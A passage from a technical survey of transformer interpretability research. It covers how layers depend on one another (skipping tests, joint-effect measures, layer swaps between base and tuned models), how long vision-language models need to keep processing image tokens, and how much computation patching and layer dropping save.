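Skipping layer 1 lowers layer 3's update by 4 when layer 2 can respond to the change, but by only 2 when layer 2's update is held fixed. The other 2 comes through layer 2, whose own update falls from 3 to 1. The two tests give the same result for neighbouring layers because there are no layers between them.

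In Llama 3.1 70B, the direct effects on later tokens were concentrated in a small number of layer pairs, often far apart in the stack. Csordás and colleagues interpret these as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, similar to induction heads. An induction head continues a repeated sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text, and it relies on an earlier layer to mark each position with the token before it. In Qwen3 32B, a single layer combined the results of many earlier layers and passed them on to later tokens.

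A direct effect shows which layers are connected, but it is measured with an altered input that never occurs in a normal run. The layers between $s$ and $\ell$ have already responded to the update, and their responses stay in the state when the update is removed. A large direct effect could therefore partly reflect this mismatch.

### Do harder problems use more depth?

If a model solves a problem in steps within a single pass, the second step must happen in a higher layer than the first, because it needs the first step's result. Problems with more steps should then make more use of the higher layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by giving each layer an importance $e_\ell$, which is the average effect on later tokens of skipping it, and calculating the average layer number weighted by importance:

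$$d = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, e_{\ell}}{\sum_{\ell} e_{\ell}}$$

For three layers with importances 3, 2 and 1, this depth score is $(3 + 4 + 3)/6 = 1.67$. Reversing the importances raises it to 2.33.

The score didn't rise with the difficulty of problems from MATH, which has five levels, or with the number of facts that must be linked to answer questions from MQuAKE. The test used 20 random examples per level.

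Another test used single arithmetic problems and replaced the state at one position and layer with an average state. Every number in the problem remained important until about the middle of the model, whichever step it belonged to. If the model had worked through the steps in order, the numbers for the last step should have remained important until later layers than the numbers for earlier steps.

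These are good reasons to doubt that the models solve long problems layer by layer, but the depth score is a coarse measure. An extra step might take only a few layers, which would hardly change an average over the whole stack. The examples were random, so they may include questions that the model can't answer, and there is no reason to expect extra computation on those. The MATH solutions also include intermediate steps, so a harder problem may take more tokens without needing more layers for each token. This last objection doesn't apply to questions with short answers, as in MQuAKE.

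The same paper has evidence that transformers can learn to use later layers for later steps. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, later steps in the calculation used more depth. The effect was stronger in a design called MoEUT, which applies the same layers repeatedly, and stronger still when the models were trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic also seemed to increase the depth it used, but a closer look showed that this mostly affected the last one or two tokens before the prediction.

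A comparison between a small and a large model supports the idea that extra layers tend to repeat the same kind of work. The researchers trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's states. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. If the extra layers performed new computations, the smaller model's states should have predicted some of the larger model's layers poorly. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others.

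### The skipping test on other kinds of model

Weak late layers could be an unavoidable result of the transformer's design or a result of how developers usually train it. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that start with a four-layer model, repeatedly insert a copy of four layers from the middle, and train the model further after each insertion. They compared the grown models with ordinary models of the same final size.

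At 1.7 billion parameters, both grown models had higher depth scores than the ordinary one, and skipping their late layers did more damage. The researchers trained a small adapter for each layer to convert its state into a prediction on a task that requires tracking variables' values. The ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. In the grown models examined for direct effects, the third layer of each four-layer block in the middle of the network depended on almost all the layers before it. So the usual pattern isn't inevitable, even for models with the same architecture and number of layers.

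It is less clear that using more depth makes a model reason better. The better of the two grown models scored 18.6 on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8 for the ordinary model, and 47.3 on a set of simple reasoning tasks, compared with 34.8. But Kapl and colleagues also tested LN-Scaling, which reduces the signal entering deeper layers so that these layers learn more. The model trained this way had a lower depth score than the ordinary model. It still scored 44.4 on the simple reasoning tasks, higher than one of the two grown models, but only 11.0 on the word problems. The depth score evidently doesn't predict reasoning performance in any simple way.

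Late layers also have weak effects in protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) applied the skipping test to 26 models of protein sequences from seven families. Many of these models fill in masked positions instead of processing the sequence from left to right, so they have no later tokens in the usual sense. For those models, the researchers skipped a layer at a random subset of positions and measured the effect on the other masked positions.

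In most model families, skipping late layers had little effect on the rest of the computation, and the contrast between early and late layers usually grew with model size. Predicting the next token can't be the only cause, since masked models show the same pattern. ESM3 and ProGen3 were partial exceptions. In ESM3, which also processes protein structure and function, skipping the earliest layers had the weakest effects. In ProGen3, which activates only part of its network for each token, the contrast didn't grow with size. In the masked models, skipping a group of early layers also had a weak effect. Siji and colleagues suggest that those layers may compute features that affect other positions only in much later layers.

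Zhang and colleagues studied models, mainly Qwen3-8B-Base, as they wrote out solutions to ten GSM8K problems. They skipped a layer either throughout the run or only while the model read the prompt. In both cases, skipping middle layers changed later updates the most. Skipping a layer only for the prompt still had an effect while the model generated its answer, so the computation at later tokens must have used what that layer had written at the prompt's positions. Results were similar in four other models. The most influential layers are therefore somewhat higher than in Llama 3.1 70B, where the first half as a whole mattered most, but in both studies the influence on later tokens fades toward the top layers.

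### What two layers produce only together

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, use a measure that extends the skipping test to groups of layers. It isolates the part of a layer's update that exists only when every layer in a chosen set has run. For two layers, we need the results of four runs from the same input $h$, with both layers, only the first, only the second, and neither:

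$$\begin{aligned} F^{\{1,2\}} &= h + g_1(h) + g_2(h + g_1(h)) \\ F^{\{1\}} &= h + g_1(h) \\ F^{\{2\}} &= h + g_2(h) \\ F^{\emptyset} &= h \end{aligned}$$

Subtracting $F^{\{1\}}$ from $F^{\{1,2\}}$ leaves what layer 2 adds after layer 1 has run. Subtracting $F^{\{2\}}$ and adding back the input removes what layer 2 would have added without layer 1:

$$U_{\{1,2\}} = F^{\{1,2\}} - F^{\{1\}} - F^{\{2\}} + F^{\emptyset} = g_2(h + g_1(h)) - g_2(h)$$

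For the small network, $U = 6 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 2$. Layer 2 adds 3. It would have added 1 without layer 1, so the remaining 2 depends on layer 1. Kim and Lim divide the length of $U$ by the length of the last layer's actual update, which here gives 2/3.

The relative change in the skipping test was also 2/3. For neighbouring layers the two measures are the same, since both compare a layer's update with the update it would have computed if the layer below had not run. To combine the results, Csordás and colleagues take the maximum over positions, whereas Kim and Lim take an average.

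For three layers, we start with the run that includes all of them, subtract the three runs with two layers, add back the three runs with one, and subtract the input. In the three-layer network this gives

$$12 - (6 + 6 + 4) + (3 + 2 + 2) - 1 = 2$$

so a third of layer 3's update of 6 exists only when all three layers run. These subtractions remove everything that single layers and pairs can account for. Larger sets follow the same pattern, with $2^k$ runs for $k$ layers, so a set of six needs 64.

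Even simple layers can produce a nonzero value. The layers in the example only multiply their input by a fixed number, yet they have a joint effect. An untrained Pythia-6.9B, with random weights, averages 0.30 for pairs of neighbouring layers. It is more informative to test whether training increases the value. Kim and Lim did this on Wikipedia text, using versions of seven older models saved at different points in training (five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B), each with at most seven billion parameters.

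| Number of neighbouring layers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, untrained | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-6.9B, last version | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.40 |
| Amber-7B, earliest version | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Amber-7B, last version | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The value grew during training in all 35 combinations of model and set size. At the start of training, it fell by roughly half with each added layer, and training removed most of that decline. In Pythia-1.4B, the values stayed close to their starting level until the model had trained on about 2.1 billion tokens.

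For a set of six layers, $U$ is the sum of 32 versions of the last layer's update, half of them with a minus sign, each from a run with a different combination of the earlier layers. This sum can be longer than the actual update, so the figure of 1.40 doesn't mean that 140% of the update depends on all six layers. If the 32 vectors were equally long but unrelated, their sum would be about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times as long as each one. A layer that reacted erratically when some layers below it were missing would therefore score highly without any joint computation. Trained layers may well do this, because removing several layers produces states that never occurred in training. Kim and Lim list these artificial states among their study's limitations. The growth for pairs, from 0.30 to 0.54, is smaller but easier to interpret.

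To test whether the joint part affects the model's output, they subtracted it from the state just after the last layer of the set and let the rest of the model run. For comparison, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, increased more from removing the joint part than from removing the random vector in all 35 cases. For sets of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing the random vector multiplied it by 2.0. The gap was sometimes much smaller, as with sets of four in Amber-7B, where the factors were 1.10 and 1.04.

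For a pair of layers, subtracting $U$ leaves $h + g_1(h) + g_2(h)$, which is what the model would compute if both layers ran in parallel on the same input. In Pythia-6.9B, this subtraction multiplied perplexity by 6.6, so the order of computation matters in that model.

The comparison with a random vector is weaker evidence than the perfect score makes it seem. Hidden states have thousands of entries, so a random direction will barely overlap with the directions that later layers use. Removing almost any part of a real update would probably do more damage than subtracting a random vector of the same length. A stricter control would remove a part of the same layer's update that is equally long but doesn't depend on the layers below.

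### Do these results conflict?

Csordás and colleagues report that late layers barely depend on one another, while Kim and Lim find that training makes neighbouring layers more interdependent in every model they tested. Both findings can be true if the interdependence is mostly in the lower layers, because Kim and Lim's main figures are averages over all layers. Their results for individual blocks of layers show how far this explains the difference.

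| Model | Layers | Pair with the strongest joint effect | Strongest block of four | Weakest block of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 21–22 | 5–8 | 18–21 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 13–14 | 2–5 | 7–10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 3–4 | 1–4 | 16–19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 29–30 | 2–5 | 13–16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 2–3 | 3–6 | 22–25 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 13–14 | 1–4 | 7–10 |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 29–30 | 27–30 | 3–6 |

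In six of the seven models, blocks of four layers have their strongest joint effects in the lowest third of the stack. Removing blocks from Pythia-6.9B confirms that these layers matter most in that model. Removing layers 3 to 6 raises its perplexity from 19.3 to 8,146, while removing layers 22 to 25 raises it only to 39.7. This fits well with the view that layers in the first half build on one another and layers in the second half mostly refine the result.

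Pairs of layers fit less well, because in five of the seven models the strongest pair is close to the top. Different measures can't explain this, since the measure for pairs is the same as in the skipping test. Using maxima instead of averages can't explain it either, because a maximum is never lower than the average of the same values. The result may partly match an exception that Csordás and colleagues found, where updates become larger again in the last few layers. Amber-7B is the clearest disagreement, as its strongest joint effects are near the top for both pairs and blocks of four.

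Other differences between the studies could explain the remaining disagreement. Llama 3.1 70B has about ten times as many parameters as the largest model Kim and Lim tested, and it was solving mathematics problems, not reading encyclopedia articles. Kim and Lim's main results cover only neighbouring layers, so they don't show how strongly distant layers depend on one another. Kim and Lim also didn't separate effects on the current token from effects on later ones, so their results don't challenge the finding that late layers hardly affect later tokens. But the broader claim that late layers work independently of one another seems to depend on the model.

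### Exchanging early and late layers between two models

Another way to test whether late layers build on early ones is to replace the early layers with those of a closely related model. Developers usually train a base model on large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions or solve particular tasks. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests all four combinations of early and late layers from these two versions. If the further-trained late layers produce their new behaviour just as well from the output of the base model's early layers, that behaviour doesn't depend on anything new in the early layers.

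Zhou first lets both models continue the same prompt until they disagree on the next token. At that point, $Y$ is the logit of the token that the later version prefers, minus the logit of the token that the base model prefers. Write $Y_{BD}$ for the result with the base model's early layers and the descendant's late layers, and so on for the other combinations. Replacing the late layers then has two effects, one measured on the base model's states and one on the descendant's own:

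$$\Delta_B = Y_{BD} - Y_{BB}, \qquad \Delta_D = Y_{DD} - Y_{DB}$$

The difference between them shows how much more the new late layers achieve when they receive the states that they trained with:

$$C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B = Y_{DD} - Y_{DB} - Y_{BD} + Y_{BB}$$

This has the same form as $F^{\{1,2\}} - F^{\{1\}} - F^{\{2\}} + F^{\emptyset}$, except that a group of layers comes from either the descendant or the base model, rather than a layer being present or absent. Suppose both layers of a base model add nothing, and its descendant is the two-layer network from before. With an input of 1, the four combinations give 6, 3, 2 and 1, and $C$ is again 2. Zhou's measure compares two logits, whereas Kim and Lim compare whole vectors.

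Two of the four combinations are hybrids, which feed one model's early states into the other model's late layers. The late layers compute their own keys and values from the states they receive. The other two combinations feed a model's early states into its own late layers. Because the state is replaced at every position, these must reproduce the model's normal output exactly, and Zhou uses them to check the software.

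Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruction-trained models on 600 prompts. The late layers started at about 60% of each model's depth.

| Model family | $C$, in logits |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.46 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.53 |

On average, the instruction-trained late layers shifted the preference by 0.76 logits on the base model's states and by 2.44 on their own model's states. The average $C$ is therefore 1.68, which means that more than two thirds of the late layers' effect on the preference depends on changes that training made in earlier layers. The late layers also moved the descendant's token to first place in 22% of cases on the base model's states and 51% on their own model's.

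The late layers of these models clearly build on the early ones. Csordás and colleagues agree that late layers use what the first half has computed, though they found that late layers depend little on *each other*. When Zhou moved the start of the late part from 40% to 90% of the depth, the average $C$ fell from 1.67 to 0.84, and it was 0.34 when the late part was only the last layer. $C$ was positive in every model family at each boundary, so even the last layer's new behaviour depends partly on changes in the layers below it.

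$C$ could also be positive if training had, for example, rotated the whole space of states. The new late layers would then work poorly on the old states even if the early layers still computed the same things. Zhou tried to correct for this by fitting such a rotation on half of the prompts and applying it to the rest. The average barely changed, from 1.609 to 1.615. The choice of tokens matters more. The effect was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements between the models, so the first disagreement isn't typical of the text as a whole.

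Further training does not always create this dependence. Zhou compared several descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, including OpenMath2, which had extra training in mathematics. On mathematical prompts, OpenMath2's late layers shifted the preference by 3.43 logits on the base model's states and by 3.28 on its own. $C$ was −0.15, with a margin of error that includes zero. The late layers had learned something substantial, but it worked just as well on the base model's states. On a broader set of 1,400 prompts, $C$ ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for Tulu Final, a descendant trained to follow instructions.

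These models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Two copies of the same base model learned to give identical answers in one of four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One copy's prompts requested the format in ordinary words, and the other's used an invented code, such as "::DAX::". Both copies learned the task almost perfectly. $C$ was higher with the code than with ordinary words, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it was higher in all six pairs of training runs.

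A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers already represent a request for JSON in ordinary words, but must learn what the code means before the late layers can use it. The results for Llama complicate this explanation. The code made the late layers depend more on the new early layers than ordinary words did, but $C$ was still negative in two of the three runs with codes, meaning that the late layers had a larger effect on the base model's states than on states from the new early layers.

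## How long do models that read images need to keep processing the image?

Before a language model can read an image, another network, the image encoder, divides the picture into small squares and produces one vector for each. A projector, often just a small network of two or three layers, then converts these vectors into the same form as the language model's word embeddings. Each square then occupies a token position, just as a word does. LLaVA-1.5, a much-studied model from 2023, splits a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into squares 14 pixels wide, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 positions. Newer models adjust the number of positions to the size of the picture and may use thousands.

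A question about the image may have only ten words, so freezing the image positions stops processing for nearly all of the input. This would save a lot of computation if the answers don't get worse, and it is a demanding test of how much processing the image needs.

The image usually comes before the question, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the image states can't reflect the question in any layer. They are the same whether the user asks about a car's colour or its number plate, and the model can select what the question requires only at the text positions.

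Text positions can still attend to the image states after those states are frozen. Researchers can also discard the image positions from some layer upward, which prevents this, or skip the image processing in one or more layers and resume it in later ones.

### Late changes that hardly affect the answer

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Attend, Transform, or Silence*, measured how much the image states change in each layer and how much of that change reaches the answer. Write $V^{\ell}$ for the image states after layer $\ell$, and $h$ for the final state at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The influence of a layer's image processing is then

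$$I^{\ell} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h}{\partial V^{\ell}}\,\big(V^{\ell} - V^{\ell-1}\big) \right\rVert$$

The derivative gives the change in $h$ for a tiny change in the image states. Multiplying it by the layer's actual change to those states estimates how much the layer moves $h$. Suppose one layer changes the image states by 4 and each unit of change moves $h$ by 0.5, so its influence is 2. If a later layer changes the states by 10 but each unit moves $h$ by 0.02, its influence is only 0.2, even though it changes the image states more.

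Luo and colleagues found this pattern in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. In LLaVA-1.5, the changes to the image states grew sharply after layer 24 while their influence kept falling.

Some of that fall is inevitable, because a later change has fewer layers left through which to affect the text. The derivative is also accurate only for small changes, and these changes are large. The researchers scaled each curve to its own maximum, so the curves show where the influence declines but not whether the remaining influence is negligible.

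A freezing test avoids these problems. The researchers fixed the image states after layer 24, so the last quarter of the layers in LLaVA-1.5 7B and the last third in Qwen3-VL-8B did not update them.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 7B, normal | Frozen | Qwen3-VL-8B, normal | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 61.9 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 61.3 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 85.9 | 86.4 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
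| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 58.2 | 57.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 69.5 | 69.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 |

No score fell by more than one point. But freezing can't lower scores once the text tokens have stopped attending to the image, so this result alone doesn't show whether the image was fully processed before that point.

Luo and colleagues also report results for ShortV, an existing method that freezes the image states in the layers where doing so seems to matter least. With 20 of LLaVA's 32 layers frozen, its GQA score fell only from 61.9 to 60.5. Only eight layers are above layer 24, so at least 12 of the frozen layers must be in the lower three quarters of the model. Much of the image processing there is therefore also unnecessary for these questions.

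### Discarding the image, or skipping one layer

Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisiPruner*, compared discarding with skipping in LLaVA-1.5 7B, which normally scores 61.95 on GQA.

| Layer | Image processing skipped in this layer only | Image discarded from this layer on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 61.66 | 59.13 |
| 26 | 61.40 | 61.91 |

Answering these questions therefore still requires the text tokens to get information from the image at layer 20 or above, though layer 20 itself hardly matters. By layer 26, they have practically all the image information needed.

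Skipping a single layer leaves the others intact, so if layer 20 doesn't pass a detail from the image to the text, layer 21 or 22 may do so. Discarding the image prevents all of these layers from passing the detail on. Testing only single skips could therefore wrongly suggest that the model no longer needs the image by layer 20.

Adding up the losses from single layers doesn't give the combined loss. Skipping layer 20 lowers the score by 0.29 points. If each of the 13 layers from 20 to 32 had the same effect, discarding the image at layer 20 would lower the score by 3.8 points, but it lowers it by 2.8. At layer 26, the same calculation predicts a loss of 3.9 points, but the actual loss is 0.04.

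In other cases, removing two parts together lowers the score by much more than the sum of the separate losses. Luo and colleagues ranked the layers of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much the model's output changed when they removed the attention part or the feed-forward part at the image positions of one layer. They then altered 28 of the 36 layers together. Without the feed-forward parts, the GQA score fell from 61.6 to 59.6, and without the attention parts it fell to 53.6. These losses add up to 10 points, but removing both parts lowered the score by 34.8 points, to 26.8. Apparently either part alone is enough to keep the image states usable, but when both are removed, the eight remaining layers of full processing are too few.

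The reversal at layer 26, where skipping one layer did more harm than discarding the image altogether, is harder to explain. Fan and colleagues suggest that the image adds noise once the text states contain the information needed from it. Image states that have missed a layer might also disrupt processing in the layers above. A difference of half a point on one benchmark is weak evidence for either explanation.

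They also looked for the layer at which the text stops using the image for each question. In the middle layers, they kept only the image positions that noticeably affected the last position of the prompt, about 10 of the 576 on average. They discarded those positions too after two layers in a row with no measurable effect. This happened at layer 23.9 on average, and the GQA score fell only to 61.0. Some questions may need the image for longer, but the average is close to the layer where Luo and colleagues froze the image states.

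### Bypassing the first layers

The language model's first layers might also be unnecessary for the image, because the encoder has already done much of the processing. A word enters the language model as an embedding that is the same in every sentence, so the early layers have to combine it with information from the words around it. An image vector, by contrast, has already passed through all the encoder's layers, which can combine information from different squares of the picture.

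In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found evidence that image vectors enter the language model partly processed. They stored the states of words from about three million picture captions at eight depths of a language model, then looked for the stored states most similar to each image vector. The image vectors entering the model most resembled word states from around layers 8 to 16, not the words' original embeddings. In the main experiments, they trained only the projector and left the language model unchanged, so the projector must have learned to produce vectors that resemble partly processed words.

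Resemblance doesn't prove that the model can do without the layers in between. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on *VisiPruner*, tested this directly in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* by training versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B in which the image entered at a higher layer.

| Image enters at | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Resisting false suggestions |
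|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input, as normal | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| Layer 4 | 58.7 | 36.6 | 56.4 | 61.2 |
| Layer 6 | 58.0 | 36.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 |
| Layer 8 | 57.9 | 35.9 | 52.7 | 61.1 |
| Layer 10 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 60.1 |

Bypassing about six layers barely changed most scores and raised the score for locating objects by two points. According to the study, this gain suggests that early processing blurs spatial information, but differences between training runs might also explain a gain of this size.

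The early layers seem to do little to the image partly because the image vectors are much longer than word embeddings, so an update of ordinary size hardly changes their direction. When the image vectors were shrunk to a hundredth of their length, the early layers transformed them as actively as text, and the model performed worse at image understanding.

These models were trained with the bypass in place, so they show only that LLaVA can learn to do without early image processing. *Skip-It?* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) bypassed early layers without retraining. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 7B on general questions fell from 56.4% to 55.3% with four layers bypassed, and to 37.0% with eight. The retrained model lost less than one point at layer 8, though on a different set of questions. The original model evidently depends on something in layers 5 to 8 that a retrained model can do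 without.

This is probably not information that the text reads from the image. *VisiPruner* tested such reading in the first seven layers of the original model. Preventing the text from attending to the image there lowered GQA from 61.95 to 57.18, which might suggest that early reading matters. The researchers then kept the total attention on the image but moved all of it to one randomly chosen image position $r$:

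$$A'_{ir} = \sum_{v \in \text{image}} A_{iv}, \qquad A'_{iv} = 0 \ \text{ for every other image position } v$$

The score was now 61.51, although the text could read only one of the 576 positions. Most of the earlier drop in the score therefore came from forcing the attention weights onto other positions, much as when Mamidanna and colleagues blocked the start token. When the researchers also stopped the image positions from attending to one another, the score was still 60.78.

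When the image enters at a later layer, the earlier layers have no image positions, so their attention heads cannot assign that weight to them. The image also skips those layers' feed-forward processing, which the attention test left in place. Either difference could explain why the model fails without retraining when the image bypasses eight layers.

In the middle layers, by contrast, text positions use information from particular parts of the image. Moving all the attention on the image to one position in these layers lowered the GQA score to 49.42, below the 51.73 from blocking that attention. In layers 9 to 15, hiding the tenth of image positions that received the most attention lowered the score to 54.09, while hiding the tenth that received the least left it at 61.93.

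### When theory predicts that skipping is safe

*Skip-It?* derives conditions for bypassing layers safely. For an image that enters after $L$ layers, the change in the model's final states is at most

$$\mu\left[(L-1)\,\varepsilon + \delta\,\frac{\lambda^{L}-1}{\lambda-1}\right]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that the image states change from one layer to the next, and $\delta$ is the most that removing the image would change the text states in one layer. The constant $\lambda$ limits how much a difference in the text states can grow within one bypassed layer, and $\mu$ limits how much a difference can grow through all the layers above the entry point. The proof assumes that such limits exist (the Lipschitz condition). Bypassing layers is therefore safe if the image states hardly change in them and hardly affect the text states there, and if the layers don't magnify small errors.

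The last requirement matters a great deal because the text term grows quickly with $\lambda$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and eight layers, the term is 0.08 if $\lambda$ is 1, but 0.49 if $\lambda$ is 1.5. Hartman and colleagues estimated the growth limits from the most that each layer's matrices can stretch a vector, and they regard the values for LLaVA-1.5 7B, all below 25, as relatively small. Yet a $\lambda$ of 25 would multiply $\delta$ by more than 16,000 over four layers, so the inequality would still be true but too loose to be useful.

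They check the first requirement by measuring the cosine distance between an image position's states in successive layers, which is zero if the direction doesn't change. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, 97% of image positions had a distance below 0.05 at layer 4, but only 27% did at layer 8. This matches the small loss from bypassing four layers and the large loss from bypassing eight.

Results from other models show that small changes in direction don't make a layer safe to bypass. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of image positions met the same threshold at layer 4, but bypassing four layers lowered accuracy on general questions from 82.3% to 58.7%. In LLaVA-NeXT, the states were even closer, with an average distance of 0.007 on questions about text and documents, but accuracy on those questions fell from 70.3% to 54.0%.

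Large changes in the image states don't mean that freezing them is unsafe either, as the freezing test in late layers showed. Cosine distance also ignores length, so doubling a vector gives a cosine distance of zero, even though it is a large change by the measure Luo and colleagues use. This could explain why *Skip-It?* finds image states stable in the late layers of LLaVA-1.5, where Luo and colleagues find that they change most.

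For late layers, the proof in *Skip-It?* assumes that the image states are frozen at the exit layer and that text tokens can still attend to them. However, the paper describes its experiments as removing the image from the model, which requires the stronger condition that the text tokens no longer use information from the image.

### Which tasks need the image for longer

Luo and colleagues also tested an existing method that discards the image from layer 16 on.

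| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 85.9 → 86.9 | 87.6 → 70.6 | 89.1 → 73.9 |
| GQA | 61.9 → 54.8 | 60.4 → 46.0 | 61.6 → 43.7 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 → 52.2 | 77.8 → 65.4 | 80.1 → 51.2 |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 31.5 → 5.2 | 84.1 → 42.4 | 82.8 → 37.0 |

By the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, the text tokens contain the information about whether an object is present, but not yet all the fine detail needed to read written words. In the newer Qwen models, even detecting an object depends on reading the image above layer 16. Relative depth doesn't explain the difference, since layer 16 is 57% of the way up Qwen2.5-VL and only 50% of the way up LLaVA.

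The encoders may be part of the reason. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* found that about 40% of LLaVA's image vectors contain no information specific to the picture. Discarding the largest group of these at the input, about 30% of all image positions, did not hurt performance and raised the score for locating objects from 54.0 to 57.7. Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 didn't show the same repetitive vectors, so the results of discarding LLaVA's vectors are a poor guide to newer models.

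Locating objects depends more on processing at image positions than answering general questions does. The same study trained one version of LLaVA without attention updates at image positions and another without feed-forward updates there. One version's score on locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2 and the other's fell to 50.6, while scores on general questions fell by at most 0.9 points in either version. The study's text attributes the larger drop to removing attention, which makes sense for a spatial task, but its detailed results attribute it to removing the feed-forward updates.

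LLaVA continues to use the image while generating longer answers. *VisiPruner* removed the image's stored keys and values from chosen layers after LLaVA had processed the prompt, so the model could not attend to the image in those layers while generating its answer. Removing them from all 32 layers lowered the score only from 62.0 to 61.7 on GQA, which has short answers, but from 31.2 to 26.1 on MM-Vet, which needs longer ones. Removing them only from layers 9 to 15 gave an MM-Vet score of 28.3, while removing them only from layers 26 to 32 gave 31.1. The model seems to use the image in its middle layers as it writes.

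Qwen2.5-VL has a similar need when it writes captions. The model has 28 layers, so an exit at layer 28 leaves it practically unchanged. When Hartman and colleagues moved the exit to layer 20, accuracy on general questions fell only from 87.4% to 85.3%, but CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, fell from 0.358 to 0.185.

Captions were much less sensitive to a late entry. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, CIDEr even rose from 0.819 to 0.902 at the lowest entry point tested. The results label this point layer 8, but the cosine distances beside it match those at layer 4 for the other tasks, so the exact layer is uncertain. Hartman and colleagues suggest that a request for a caption needs less early processing than a specific question, because the text positions don't need to compute which part of the picture is relevant.

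## How much computation does replacing layers save?

Replacing layer outputs can save computation in two unrelated ways. A researcher who patches the same prompt many times can start each run at the patched layer instead of repeating the layers below it, and the result is exactly the same as running every layer. If some tokens don't need the upper layers, software can also skip those layers for them in ordinary use, though this usually makes the model less accurate.

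### Restarting a patched run from a stored layer

Suppose a researcher patches the state that enters each of 32 layers in turn, with one run per layer. Running the whole model every time takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 layer evaluations. But a patch at the input of layer 20 can't affect layers 1 to 19, so the run can start at layer 20 from states stored during the unpatched run, which leaves only 13 layers. Over all 32 patches, the cost is

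$$32 + 31 + \dots + 1 = \frac{32 \times 33}{2} = 528$$

layer evaluations, or 48% less. The unpatched run costs another 32, but the researcher usually needs it anyway for comparison.

The saving is larger when each patch changes only one position, because the patch can't affect earlier positions either. On the seven-token Merkel prompt, patching every position at every layer takes 224 runs. If each run processes all seven positions in all 32 layers, the total is 50,176 evaluations, counting one position in one layer as one evaluation. If the software recomputes only the patched position and those after it, and only from the patched layer upward, the total falls to (7 + 6 + … + 1) × (32 + 31 + … + 1) = 14,784, or 29% as many.

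In exchange, the researcher has to store the states. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, at two bytes per number, this takes

$$1{,}000 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \approx 262 \text{ million bytes}$$

or about 262 MB. A thousand such prompts would need 262 GB, while the Merkel prompt needs less than 2 MB. Storing other activations as well can take far more. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, part of a software library for this kind of research, also keeps each head's attention weights, one for every pair of positions. With 32 heads per layer, those weights alone would take about 2 GB for the same 1,000 tokens. The library can move stored values out of the graphics processor's memory, but operations on them then become much slower.

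A run can restart only at the lowest layer where something has changed. If a researcher edits the weights of layer 3, the stored states from layer 3 upward are out of date. In causal tracing, each new sample of noise needs a fresh run from the embeddings. Restarting also requires the stored states at all the positions that later computation depends on, not just the patched one. If the model writes a longer answer, restarting saves no computation on the new tokens, because each one has to start at layer 1, where it attends to the prompt's keys and values.

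### Dropping the examples above a middle layer

In their translation experiment, Sia and colleagues found that Llama 7B no longer needed the examples in its prompt after about halfway through its layers. They estimated how much computation dropping the examples at that point could save.

Suppose the prompt has $k$ examples, each a sentence with its translation, and the new sentence with its translation is about as long as one example. Processing all $k + 1$ pairs in $n$ layers costs $n(k+1)$ units. Dropping the examples after layer $r$ saves $n - r$ units for each one, so the share saved is

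$$\frac{k(n-r)}{n(k+1)} = \frac{n-r}{n} \times \frac{k}{k+1}$$

With 32 layers, $r = 14$ and five examples, the saving is 0.5625 × 0.833, or 47%, which Sia and colleagues give as approximately 45%. This figure is calculated rather than timed, and it assumes that every token requires the same computation in every layer and that the scores have levelled off by layer 14. For translation into French, they levelled off at about layer 18, which reduces the calculated saving to 36%.

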